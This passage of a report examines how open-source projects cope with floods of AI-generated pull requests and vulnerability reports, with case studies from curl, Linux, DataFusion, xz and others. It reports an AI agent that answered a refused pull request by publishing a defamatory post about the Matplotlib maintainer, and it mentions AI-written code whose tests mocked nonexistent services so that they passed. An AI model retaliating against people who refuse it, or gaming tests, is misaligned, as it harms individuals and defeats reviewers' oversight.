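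These rates can't be compared directly with the 13.9%, because many of the pull requests they cover involved no AI. For example, if contributors to the eight projects used AI for 30% of their changes (an invented figure), a 4.56% rate would mean that they disclosed it in about 15% of those changes.

Honest contributors can disagree about what needs disclosing. Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in Rust, exempts tools that complete a single line but not those that complete a whole function. Its rule of thumb is that a completion with several semicolons counts as AI-generated code.

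Disclosing AI use can also hurt the contributor. Click's maintainers closed at least one pull request because they don't allow generative AI at all, so a contributor who discloses its use to them is admitting to a violation. The developers of webpack, which bundles code for websites, try to encourage disclosure. Under their *Governance ai policy*, they may doubt that a person has checked a change if it seems to rely heavily on AI and the contributor hasn't mentioned it. This matters only if a maintainer notices the undisclosed AI use.

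### First offences and repeat offences

Penalties can escalate only for repeat offenders. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had just one, so most people in the data would never have reached a second penalty.

Counting changes instead of people gives a different result. The average repository had 15.88 flagged authors, for a total of 1,207 author-project pairs. Each pair accounts for one first flagged pull request, and the other 579, about a third of the total, were an author's second or later flagged change in the same project. One author had 52. Blocking people after their first flag could have prevented some of these, but not those that arrived before a maintainer had looked at the first. It would have helped Click little, because at most 35 of its 256 flagged authors had a second flagged change there.

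Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) describes an issue in the Transformers repository that asked for the same mechanical edit in many files. Thirty-nine people each sent a nearly identical pull request for a different file, and a maintainer who reviewed them one by one would have done the same work 39 times. Penalties that rise with each person's record can't prevent first offences by many people from adding up like this, but combining the changes into a single pull request would.

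The median of one doesn't show that a first refusal works. Some authors may have learned from it, but others may have lost interest, been blocked or returned under another name. The data also don't include flags in repositories outside the sample. Flagging peaked in May 2026 and the data end in July, so many authors had only a few weeks to be flagged again. A better test would follow flagged authors for a year and compare those who received an explanation with those who didn't.

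According to Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers*, maintainers will probably close, without review, any pull request that appears to be agent-written, and may block people who submit such requests repeatedly or maliciously. Hugging Face also asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents at all for now. A later part of the guide welcomes AI-assisted contributions that the contributor has coordinated and checked, so a newcomer who reads only that part could break the rule.

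Closing a pull request does its author little harm, but publicly labelling it slop may do more. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) quotes a project owner who promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge". A student who uses a real name and hopes to show the account to employers has reason to fear the label, while someone with a disposable account can ignore it. A label used as a first penalty is therefore hardest on the people most likely to respond to a private warning.

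### Did maintainers give a reason?

Raskin and colleagues' table lists 439 flagged pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason, about a quarter of the 1,779 the researchers could still read. The table doesn't support their claim that maintainers gave no reason for most of the flagged pull requests.

The table has 635 entries for about 745 pull requests in Transformers and Click combined, so at least 100 have no entry. Adding 100 to the unexplained cases would raise the unexplained share only to about 30%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers used "most" loosely to mean "the largest group". They also write that a large majority of closures were for breaking an AI policy or because of the author's profile, but the table has only 235 entries for those two reasons combined.

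The two largest repositories also distort the result, because they account for 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. In the other 74 repositories, only about one in ten flagged pull requests lacked a reason from maintainers.

| Maintainers' reason | All 76 repositories | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
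| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| No value to the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |
| Failed build | 42 | 40 |

The table leaves out the less common reasons and those that bots gave. Some pull requests had more than one reason, so the rows overlap.

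Some of these reasons are much fairer to contributors than others. A contributor can fix a change that fails to build and try again, or look up a written policy they broke. But nobody can easily disprove that a change looks AI-generated, just as kernel maintainers couldn't prove that an untagged patch was AI-generated. Outside the two largest repositories, maintainers cited this reason or the author's profile 147 times and gave no reason in 100 cases. Weak reasons may therefore be a bigger problem than missing reasons for most projects in the study.

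A profile can still be useful evidence. A new account that opens many pull requests within a few hours probably hasn't checked them all. But newness alone doesn't distinguish an honest newcomer from a banned person who has returned. Hugging Face considered blocking people by account age or past merges but worried about excluding new contributors. Even so, a bot in Transformers lists "New GitHub account" among its common reasons for flagging a pull request. In the survey for *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 58% of practitioners said they were likely to use signals such as account age to mark submissions for closer scrutiny. Marking submissions is gentler than closing them because a careful newcomer still gets a review.

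Maintainers often reject ordinary changes without a word too. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected pull requests from AIDev, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. They found no feedback on 69.0% of the agent ones and 62.4% of the human ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Other samples of rejected agent pull requests gave different figures, partly because the researchers defined silence differently:

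- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found no explanation for 59 of 92 (64%).
- *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found no meaningful human interaction on 228 of 600 (38%).
- *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 117 of 353 (33%).

Authors closed some of these pull requests themselves, so not all of the silence came from maintainers. Still, these figures show no sign that maintainers explain themselves less when they suspect slop.

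### Why maintainers refuse without discussion

Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers who give no reason may be tired, may have agreed not to answer such submissions, or may have discussed them privately. Many projects have also explained in advance why they won't discuss every refusal.

The most common explanation is the time and effort a reply takes. Cookiecutter Django, a project that provides website templates, compares AI submissions in its *Generative AI* document to a denial-of-service attack on human effort, because a single prompt can create hours of careful review work. Its maintainers block accounts that repeatedly send automated pull requests or comments. In the practitioner survey, 71% said they were likely to close submissions without a review if they had obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites or missing approval.

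Another explanation for these refusals is that the contributor won't learn anything from the review. The developers of Asterisk, which runs telephone systems, think review should benefit both sides. Asterisk's *AI Policy* therefore lets them close a pull request that seems fully AI-generated if its author has engaged little or not at all. Reviewers with access to AI tools could generate the code more efficiently themselves.

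Hugging Face's experience complicates this argument. Many of the first-time contributors to Transformers were students and junior developers who thought they were helping and couldn't tell that their agent's output was poor. Contributors like these could learn from being told why their change was refused, and may otherwise send the same kind of change to the next project.

Some maintainers also want to avoid arguing repeatedly about the same boundary. Yang and colleagues found that projects that exclude AI-generated work do so partly to settle the question before review begins. The creator of the drawing tool tldraw went further and decided to close all outside pull requests automatically. Ruiz (2026) points out in *Stay away from my trash!* that tldraw already accepts AI-written code, so detecting AI wouldn't solve its problem. Closing all outside pull requests also shuts out good contributors,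 but it doesn't accuse any of them of sending slop.

A short standard reply would save much of the time needed to explain a refusal. In *ai pr policy*, the developer willmcgugan accepts AI-generated pull requests if they fill in the project's template, name the agent and link to a solution he has approved. He reserves the right to close any others without comment, but plans to link to the policy when he closes them, so that contributors can check which condition they missed. If each standard reply took a minute, explaining all 439 unexplained refusals would have taken a little over seven hours.

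### Protests and appeals

Pull request authors protested in only 4.1% of cases, or about 73 in total. Some questioned the decision, denied using AI or asked the maintainer to reopen the change, while others attacked the maintainers.

Raskin and colleagues take the low rate of protests as some reassurance that maintainers were flagging the right changes. This is weak evidence, because a contributor who spent five minutes on a prompt has little reason to appeal even if the maintainer was wrong, and a newcomer who wrote the patch by hand may go elsewhere. The researchers don't report how many protests succeeded. Projects merged only 11 of the flagged changes, but the search might have missed pull requests whose label a maintainer removed after accepting a protest.

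Under Ostrom's sixth principle, disputes should be settled quickly, locally and at low cost. Closing a pull request within hours is quick and takes little effort, but it settles a dispute only if somebody listens to the contributor. In Valencia's irrigation court, the syndic whose canal was involved took no part in the decision. A contributor who protests in a pull request, however, may get an answer only from the maintainer who closed it.

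Baltes and colleagues propose that contributors should be able to ask a designated maintainer to reconsider a rejection. They also propose that maintainers return an incomplete contribution with a request for the missing evidence, and limit a contributor's rights only after repeated violations. At the observed rate of protests, a project would have had about one appeal to consider in two years, although more people might appeal if they knew someone else would decide.

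A few projects already have a simpler route. Electron, a desktop application framework, uses a bot that invites authors to resubmit pull requests they think it closed by mistake. The bot for Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks human authors who have tested their change to add a screenshot or video. An honest contributor can do that in a few minutes, and maintainers don't have to decide whether AI wrote the code. But a coding agent can also produce a screenshot, so someone still has to check that it shows the change working.

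## Case reports from projects under heavy load

Closing bad submissions quickly protects reviewers from overload only while most of the extra submissions are bad. The developers of curl spent 2025 dealing with a large number of worthless security reports. In 2026 most of the reports were accurate, and the developers had more work than before.

### curl: false reports, then accurate ones

In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many projects. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, this bug bounty paid out more than $100,000 and led to the discovery of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

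By 2025 many reporters were sending AI-written descriptions of faults that didn't exist. LWN, a Linux news site, describes several ways Stenberg tried to stop them. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people answered honestly for only three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In the end the project removed the reward and closed the bounty on 31 January 2026.

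Removing a reward has an advantage over a ban because it works on people the project can't identify. In the earlier submission model, it lowers the contributor's private benefit, so a report has to be more promising before it is worth sending. Reports did fall sharply in February. But curl had moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and some reporters may not have found the new address, as Stenberg acknowledged in *curl security moves again* (2026).

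On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments. By April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl's developers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, slightly more than before AI tools were common. Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, asked other developers on Mastodon whether they saw the same thing, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Git and Python, said they did. Ending curl's bounty can't have caused the change in all those projects, so better AI tools are the more likely explanation.

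One Thursday in May, curl received 18 security reports in 24 hours. Stenberg told the project's mailing list that curl used to get that many in two months. He was spending nearly all his working days on reports, and he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

Better reports didn't reduce the work, because a real vulnerability takes longer to deal with than a false one. A maintainer can close a false report once it is shown to be false, but for a real one someone has to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory and agree on all of this with the reporter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false report takes two hours and a real one takes ten. A hundred reports, five of them real, would take 240 hours. Two hundred reports, 30 of them real, would take 640. Even if clearer reports halved the time needed to dismiss a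 false one, those two hundred would still take 470.

A correct report can also have little value. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 findings at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's developers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards. So 41 of the 45 were real problems, but most were ones no user had ever run into. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote. curl has some leverage over this sender because its developers had signed up for the scans, and Stenberg suggested that they might leave if the findings stayed this trivial.

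The curl developers can't simply ignore AI-assisted reports. One such report came from a researcher at Anthropic, who used a scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. In rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The developers shortened their release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out. They also can't refuse to recognise minor vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl declines to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it.

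Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, as ordinary GitHub issues. Stenberg describes this as a way to survive. He hopes more people will help assess and fix the vulnerabilities, though he doesn't expect each report to take less work. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He accepts this because flaws below high severity aren't terrible, and the project still keeps reports of more serious ones private. The developers have also raised the threshold for classifying a flaw as even a low-severity vulnerability.

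By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Users are safer as a result, but most of the reporters had never contacted the project before, and the same few maintainers had to make the repairs.

Stenberg doesn't call these reports slop, because they are usually right. Baltes and colleagues think the padding is slop even when the finding is real, since a reviewer has to read hundreds of repetitive lines that don't help assess the finding. Stenberg asks for much the same remedy as they do, a first paragraph in which the reporter explains the problem in their own words.

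### Linux: many reports of the same bug

The Linux kernel's security team takes reports on a private mailing list so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before there is a fix. Willy Tarreau, a developer who works with the list, said the team received two or three reports a week around 2024, then about ten a week over the following year, with AI slop accounting for the increase (quoted in Willison, 2026). In early 2026 it was getting five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

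Tarreau also said that every day, two different people would report the same bug after finding it with similar tools, which had never happened before. By May, Linus Torvalds was complaining that "enormous duplication" had made the list almost unmanageable, as GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reports.

Duplicate bug reports, unlike slop, can waste reviewers' time even when they are accurate and well written. The first report of a bug may be very valuable, but the second is worth almost nothing to the project, and somebody has to read it to find that out. Greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because tools that reliably find real bugs will tend to find the same ones.

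The private list added to the duplication, since reporters couldn't see what others had already sent. On 6 May Torvalds proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI should be public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that this would help the team a lot, and two days later he posted a draft. The rule was in the Linux kernel's documentation by the middle of the month. *Security bugs* requires anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should still keep back the code that triggers the bug and let maintainers ask for it privately.

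The reasoning is that secrecy gives little protection when attackers can run the same tools. This is sensible, although a public report will sometimes tip off an attacker who hadn't looked. The rule also lets reporters monitor themselves by searching for their bug before they send it. But it relies on them to admit that they used AI, which many kernel contributors didn't do when the project asked for a tag. Tarreau's figures predate the rule, so they can't show whether it reduced duplicates.

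Another of Tarreau's proposals in spring 2026 set requirements for AI-assisted reports, including their length and format. In the text that Greg KH (2026) quotes in *Documentation*, Tarreau warned that maintainers might ignore reports that nobody had checked by hand. These measures help with slop, but not with a checked, concise report of a bug that three other people have also found.

### Apache DataFusion: 500 open pull requests

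curl and the kernel list were short of people to handle reports. At Apache DataFusion, a query engine that developers build into databases and other data systems, the shortage was in code review. In summer 2026 the project had about 300 open pull requests, and by mid-October it had 500. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, adds that the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Some had submitted more than 500 across GitHub.

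Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, used to put newcomers first because the project needed people to write code and he saw teaching them as an investment in the community. He changed his mind in October. Lamb (2026) explains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that the project now had far more code than it could review, and that the stream of new submissions meant he often took weeks to reply to long-standing contributors. When he asked newcomers questions, they frequently replied within minutes with what looked like unedited AI output.

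He now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has already approved, and accounts over a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. He admits that this makes it harder for newcomers to get the reviews they need to build a record, but he is confident that motivated ones will find a way. He also thinks they lose less than they once would have, because AI tools can now teach programming faster than an overworked maintainer can. That may be true of programming in general, but it is less convincing for the knowledge a future DataFusion maintainer needs, much of which is in the current maintainers' heads.

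The project made four changes:

- After a public discussion, it limited people without write access to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts.
- It told autonomous agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and began closing those that lacked it sooner.
- Maintainers used a script to find very prolific authors, and closed their pull requests more readily if they left comments unanswered or pasted in an agent's replies.
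- Contributors' changes now go through automatic testing on the contributors' own GitHub allowance.

The last change had the clearest result. DataFusion shares its testing machines with the Apache Software Foundation's other projects. Before the change, jobs that had once started within a minute or two sometimes waited more than seven hours. The wait is now back to minutes. This is an example of Ostrom's principle of fit, because contributors now supply the testing time that their own changes use. The new policy was also easy to enforce, because a computer can assign testing time to an account without anyone judging whether a code change is careless.

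Reviewers' time is harder to assign. The limit was in place by 19 October, but the number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote on 1 December, at least six weeks later. It might have climbed faster without the limit, which stops one person from opening 12 in an evening and makes contributors choose which changes matter most to them. Even so, 200 newcomers with three each could have 600 open, and whenever a maintainer closes one without a review, its author can open another.

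Lamb has had better results with a slower method. He keeps asking for changes until he understands the code. One change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after he asked the contributor several times to read the comments and put them in their own words. Another began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and the project merged 191. These reviews must have taken much of his time, but everyone who later works on that code will have less to read. Lamb was responding partly to other maintainers, some of whom had started approving changes seemingly just because a coding agent had.

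### What GitHub allows a project to enforce

A project can enforce its rules only with the tools its hosting site provides. For years, a project on GitHub had no built-in way to close its pull requests to strangers. GitHub added that option in February 2026 and a cap on pull requests from people without write access in June. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* compares the projects' situation to that of early internet discussion groups, which absorbed a crowd of new students each September until the 1990s, when newcomers started arriving all year. In the same post, GitHub announced a way to delete abusive pull requests and said it was considering a setting that would require a linked issue before anyone could open a pull request.

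curl's brief move to GitHub shows what happens when a tool is missing. Stenberg had wanted a system in which his team could ban abusive reporters, label reports as slop, limit how many a person sends and set a minimum age for accounts. GitHub's system for private security reports had no button to block a user and no labels. The team couldn't discuss a reporter's behaviour without the reporter seeing it, or publish the invalid reports, which curl does as a matter of principle. Moving to another host wouldn't have helped much, because GitLab, Codeberg and the others mostly don't offer a comparable system. So curl returned to a company whose main business is bug bounties, without offering one.

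If DataFusion blocks an account that has opened 500 pull requests, the account can carry on in every other repository. Only GitHub can block it everywhere or make a replacement account harder to get. This power would worry a contributor whom GitHub wrongly excluded, for the same reason that a shared identifier would.

The platform also influences why people contribute. GitHub acknowledges that it still thinks of contributions mainly as code, and is looking at ways to credit other work, such as sorting through bug reports. That could reduce the reward for sending unneeded pull requests. But GitHub also sells Copilot, one of the tools people use to produce them, so its interests only partly match the maintainers'. It has left every restriction optional, partly because restrictions can do the most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith.

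### Vouching, and projects that closed to outside code

Maintainers of some projects now vet contributors before looking at their code. The developers of the terminal program Ghostty accept pull requests only from people a maintainer has vouched for. Newcomers can take part in discussions and ask for a vouch, and once they have one, they can submit pull requests without asking again. Mitchell Hashimoto has published the system, called Vouch, for other projects to use.

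This is a boundary in Ostrom's sense, unlike a label on AI-generated code, and it makes a banned account harder to replace. A maintainer still has to judge each newcomer, but a short discussion of a bug takes less time to read than a patch. The weak point is that the newcomer can also use an AI tool to write the discussion.

*Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes two projects that went a step further. OpenAI's developers used to accept outside contributions to Codex, the company's coding agent, but now accept them only by invitation. The developers of Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accept public pull requests. Both teams still want bug reports and analysis, and Ladybird's developers also welcome testing, security reports and discussion of web standards. Both rules apply regardless of how an outsider wrote the code, and the maintainers use coding agents heavily themselves.

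A maintainer who understands a problem can have an agent write the fix, and then has to check a change whose purpose they already know. With a stranger's pull request, they must first work out what the stranger was trying to do. If reading a good bug report and directing an agent takes an hour, and reviewing the stranger's patch takes two, the report is more useful to the maintainer than the patch that came with it.

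Robles and German call a project like this a stewardship community. A small core decides what goes into the code and writes it, while a wider community contributes knowledge. They borrow the name from institutions such as land trusts, which look after land on behalf of the people who use it. A land trust is meant to last forever, so it treats finding and training the next stewards as part of its job. Open-source projects have usually relied on future stewards to show up on their own and start sending patches.

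When a project closes its code to outsiders, newcomers can no longer start on the path to becoming a maintainer by their own effort, because someone inside has to choose them. Robles and German expect insiders to choose people like themselves, which could make the group narrower with each generation. Users who want something the core team doesn't care about can also no longer build it and offer it to the project, so they can only ask for it.

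The harm would be hard to notice because a few maintainers with good agents may produce more than a large team did, making the project look healthier while fewer and fewer people understand it. Robles and German have no data on this yet, since the closures are too recent for anyone to have needed a successor. They argue that a project that closes must plan deliberately for new maintainers, not that it should reopen without limits. Such a project could, for example, invite people who have sent several excellent bug reports to work alongside the core maintainers, though that would use some of the time that closing saved.

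A project that stops accepting outside code can still get trouble through other channels. All of curl's trouble in 2026 came through vulnerability reports, which Ladybird still accepts and could hardly refuse.

### xz: earned trust and bad faith

xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, needed a second maintainer when the attack on it began. An account called Jia Tan started sending patches in 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz without pay, told its mailing list in 2022 that long-term mental health problems were among the things limiting his work. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over some control. Jia Tan gained write access and was publishing releases by 2023.

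In February 2024 one of those releases contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key take over the machine through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it about a month later while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual.

Jia Tan looked trustworthy by every measure of ownership. The account had written a large share of the recent code, had authority over it and answered for it in public. A vouching rule would not have stopped the account, since Collin would surely have vouched for it. Projects that exempt established contributors from their AI rules, or check their work less, rely on the same kind of record. Reading each change in the repository might not have exposed the backdoor either, because a script that activated it was only in the packages that users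 downloaded.

This attack did not involve coding agents. It took more than two years of useful work, which is one reason such attacks have been rare. AI tools can now do much of that work. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) relays second-hand stories of people who set up automated accounts that first build trust with valid contributions and then do damage. Wasser had also recently banned an agent account from a project after the account reviewed other people's changes and sent dozens of pull requests within hours. A human newcomer would have needed weeks or months to do that much.

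Freund used software that depended on xz but didn't maintain xz itself, and he had a reason to care about a half-second delay. In that respect he resembles the farmer near Valencia who noticed that his neighbour's gate was still open. But once Freund had noticed the problem, nobody could do much to the offender. GitHub suspended the account, and the person or group behind it has never been publicly identified.

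### An agent that contested a refusal

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request intended to make Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, slightly faster. It addressed an issue labeled "Good first issue", meaning the work was intended for beginners (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand the change. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the request.

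The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending pull requests to other projects.

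Shambaugh thought it very unlikely that a human had told the agent to do this. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. Anyone can install OpenClaw on their own computer, so no company could switch the agent off, and Shambaugh had no way to find out whose computer was running it.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He had given the agent its own accounts and switched it between AI models from different companies. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh. Outsiders cannot check his version of events, which is also the one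 most favourable to him.

Matplotlib had few people or things it could usefully sanction. It could block the account, but a new one is free. Like an AI reviewer, the agent had no standing to lose, and its operator could change the model or erase the agent's record of what happened. The operator had something to lose only if people knew who he was. The companies whose models he used hadn't deployed the agent, and each may have handled only part of its work.

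Only Shambaugh had a reputation at stake. He contributes under his own name, and he worried that an employer's AI tool might find the post and conclude that he was a bigot. Sanctions among developers depend heavily on reputation, but here the sanction fell on the maintainer. The agent's operator could damage a maintainer's standing, even by neglect, while having none in the project himself. Shambaugh refused the change calmly, but few maintainers will do the same if they expect a post like this. Most other agents that projects turn away don't reply with a blog post.

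A rule that a named human must submit every change would have given Matplotlib someone to ask, but it would not have stopped this operator, who could have typed in any name. Hosting sites are better placed to help because they could require anyone who runs an automated account to register a real person as responsible for it, and keep that person's name private unless there is a serious complaint.

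### How far to trust the testimony

Nearly all these accounts come from maintainers who were struggling and chose to write about it. Maintainers with manageable queues have little reason to publish, and those who have quit may have even less, so we can't tell from these cases how many projects are in trouble. In the 294 popular repositories that researchers followed through 2025, pull requests exceeded projections by only about 7%. DataFusion fared far worse, but that was a year later, when agents were better.

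The facts in these reports are fairly reliable. Anyone can count DataFusion's open pull requests or read the reports that curl has published, and neither Lamb nor Stenberg is hostile to AI. Their explanations are less certain because they changed several things at once. Stenberg said he couldn't separate the effect of ending the bounty from that of moving to GitHub. DataFusion introduced its limits over a few months while submissions were still increasing.

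The 1,154 forum posts that Baltes and colleagues analysed are weaker evidence of scale, for the reason given earlier, but some are very specific. One developer described AI-generated code that called external services that didn't exist, along with tests that mocked those services, so everything passed. A reviewer complained that colleagues were "literally just using you to do their job" by feeding review comments to the tool as the next prompt. Lamb describes much the same exchange at DataFusion, so it happens outside those forums too.

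Fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects talked for more than two hours at EuroPython 2026, in a pilot group run by pyOpenSci, an organisation that supports scientific software. Wasser reports that they kept returning to the loss of human contact, though the organisers had expected to hear about review time. Many had enjoyed helping people fix bugs they had found, and that had kept them going through the duller work. Now they often couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person. One had told a contributor that a change looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that he had written it the night before.

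If this is typical, projects may lose reviewers for reasons that a cap on pull requests won't address. Reviewer capacity depends on people wanting to review, and a volunteer may be more willing to do another hour after helping a grateful newcomer than after dealing with a pasted reply. Some people in the group had already left the industry because of the strain, while others had fully adopted AI tools. Fifteen people at one conference can't show which reaction is more common, and the organisers are planning more groups, which will be smaller.

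Miguel de Icaza has had a much better experience. He maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests now involve AI. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) reports that early AI-generated fixes hid symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year they have mostly been close to correct. People who once sent complaints now send patches, and he treats each patch as proof that a real user had a real problem.

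He also reviews differently from Lamb. Before reading a patch closely, he pays to run it through review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and passes the results to the contributor. These tools often find design flaws that would have taken him hours to trace. If the contributor disappears, he finishes the work himself. He still expects contributors to understand the problem, test the fix and take part in the review, but he considers the decision to merge his own responsibility.

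De Icaza's approach may not suit the other maintainers' projects, because SwiftTerm is smaller, one person makes its decisions, and its contributors seem mostly to be people who use it. Many of DataFusion's contributors apparently did not use it, and Lamb now puts actual users first. De Icaza has also met contributors who paste his comments into a chatbot and use its output to argue with him. He finds them infuriating, but there are few of them, and he accepts that a large project with a handful of overstretched reviewers has a harder problem.

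He had a worse experience as a contributor. He offered a small bug fix to Godot, a popular program for making games, and disclosed that he had used AI. His team was already using the fix in its own software. Godot's maintainers rejected it under their AI rules, which he understands given how many submissions they get. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements to Godot that it could have offered, but it now keeps them in its own copy, which AI tools have made easy to maintain.
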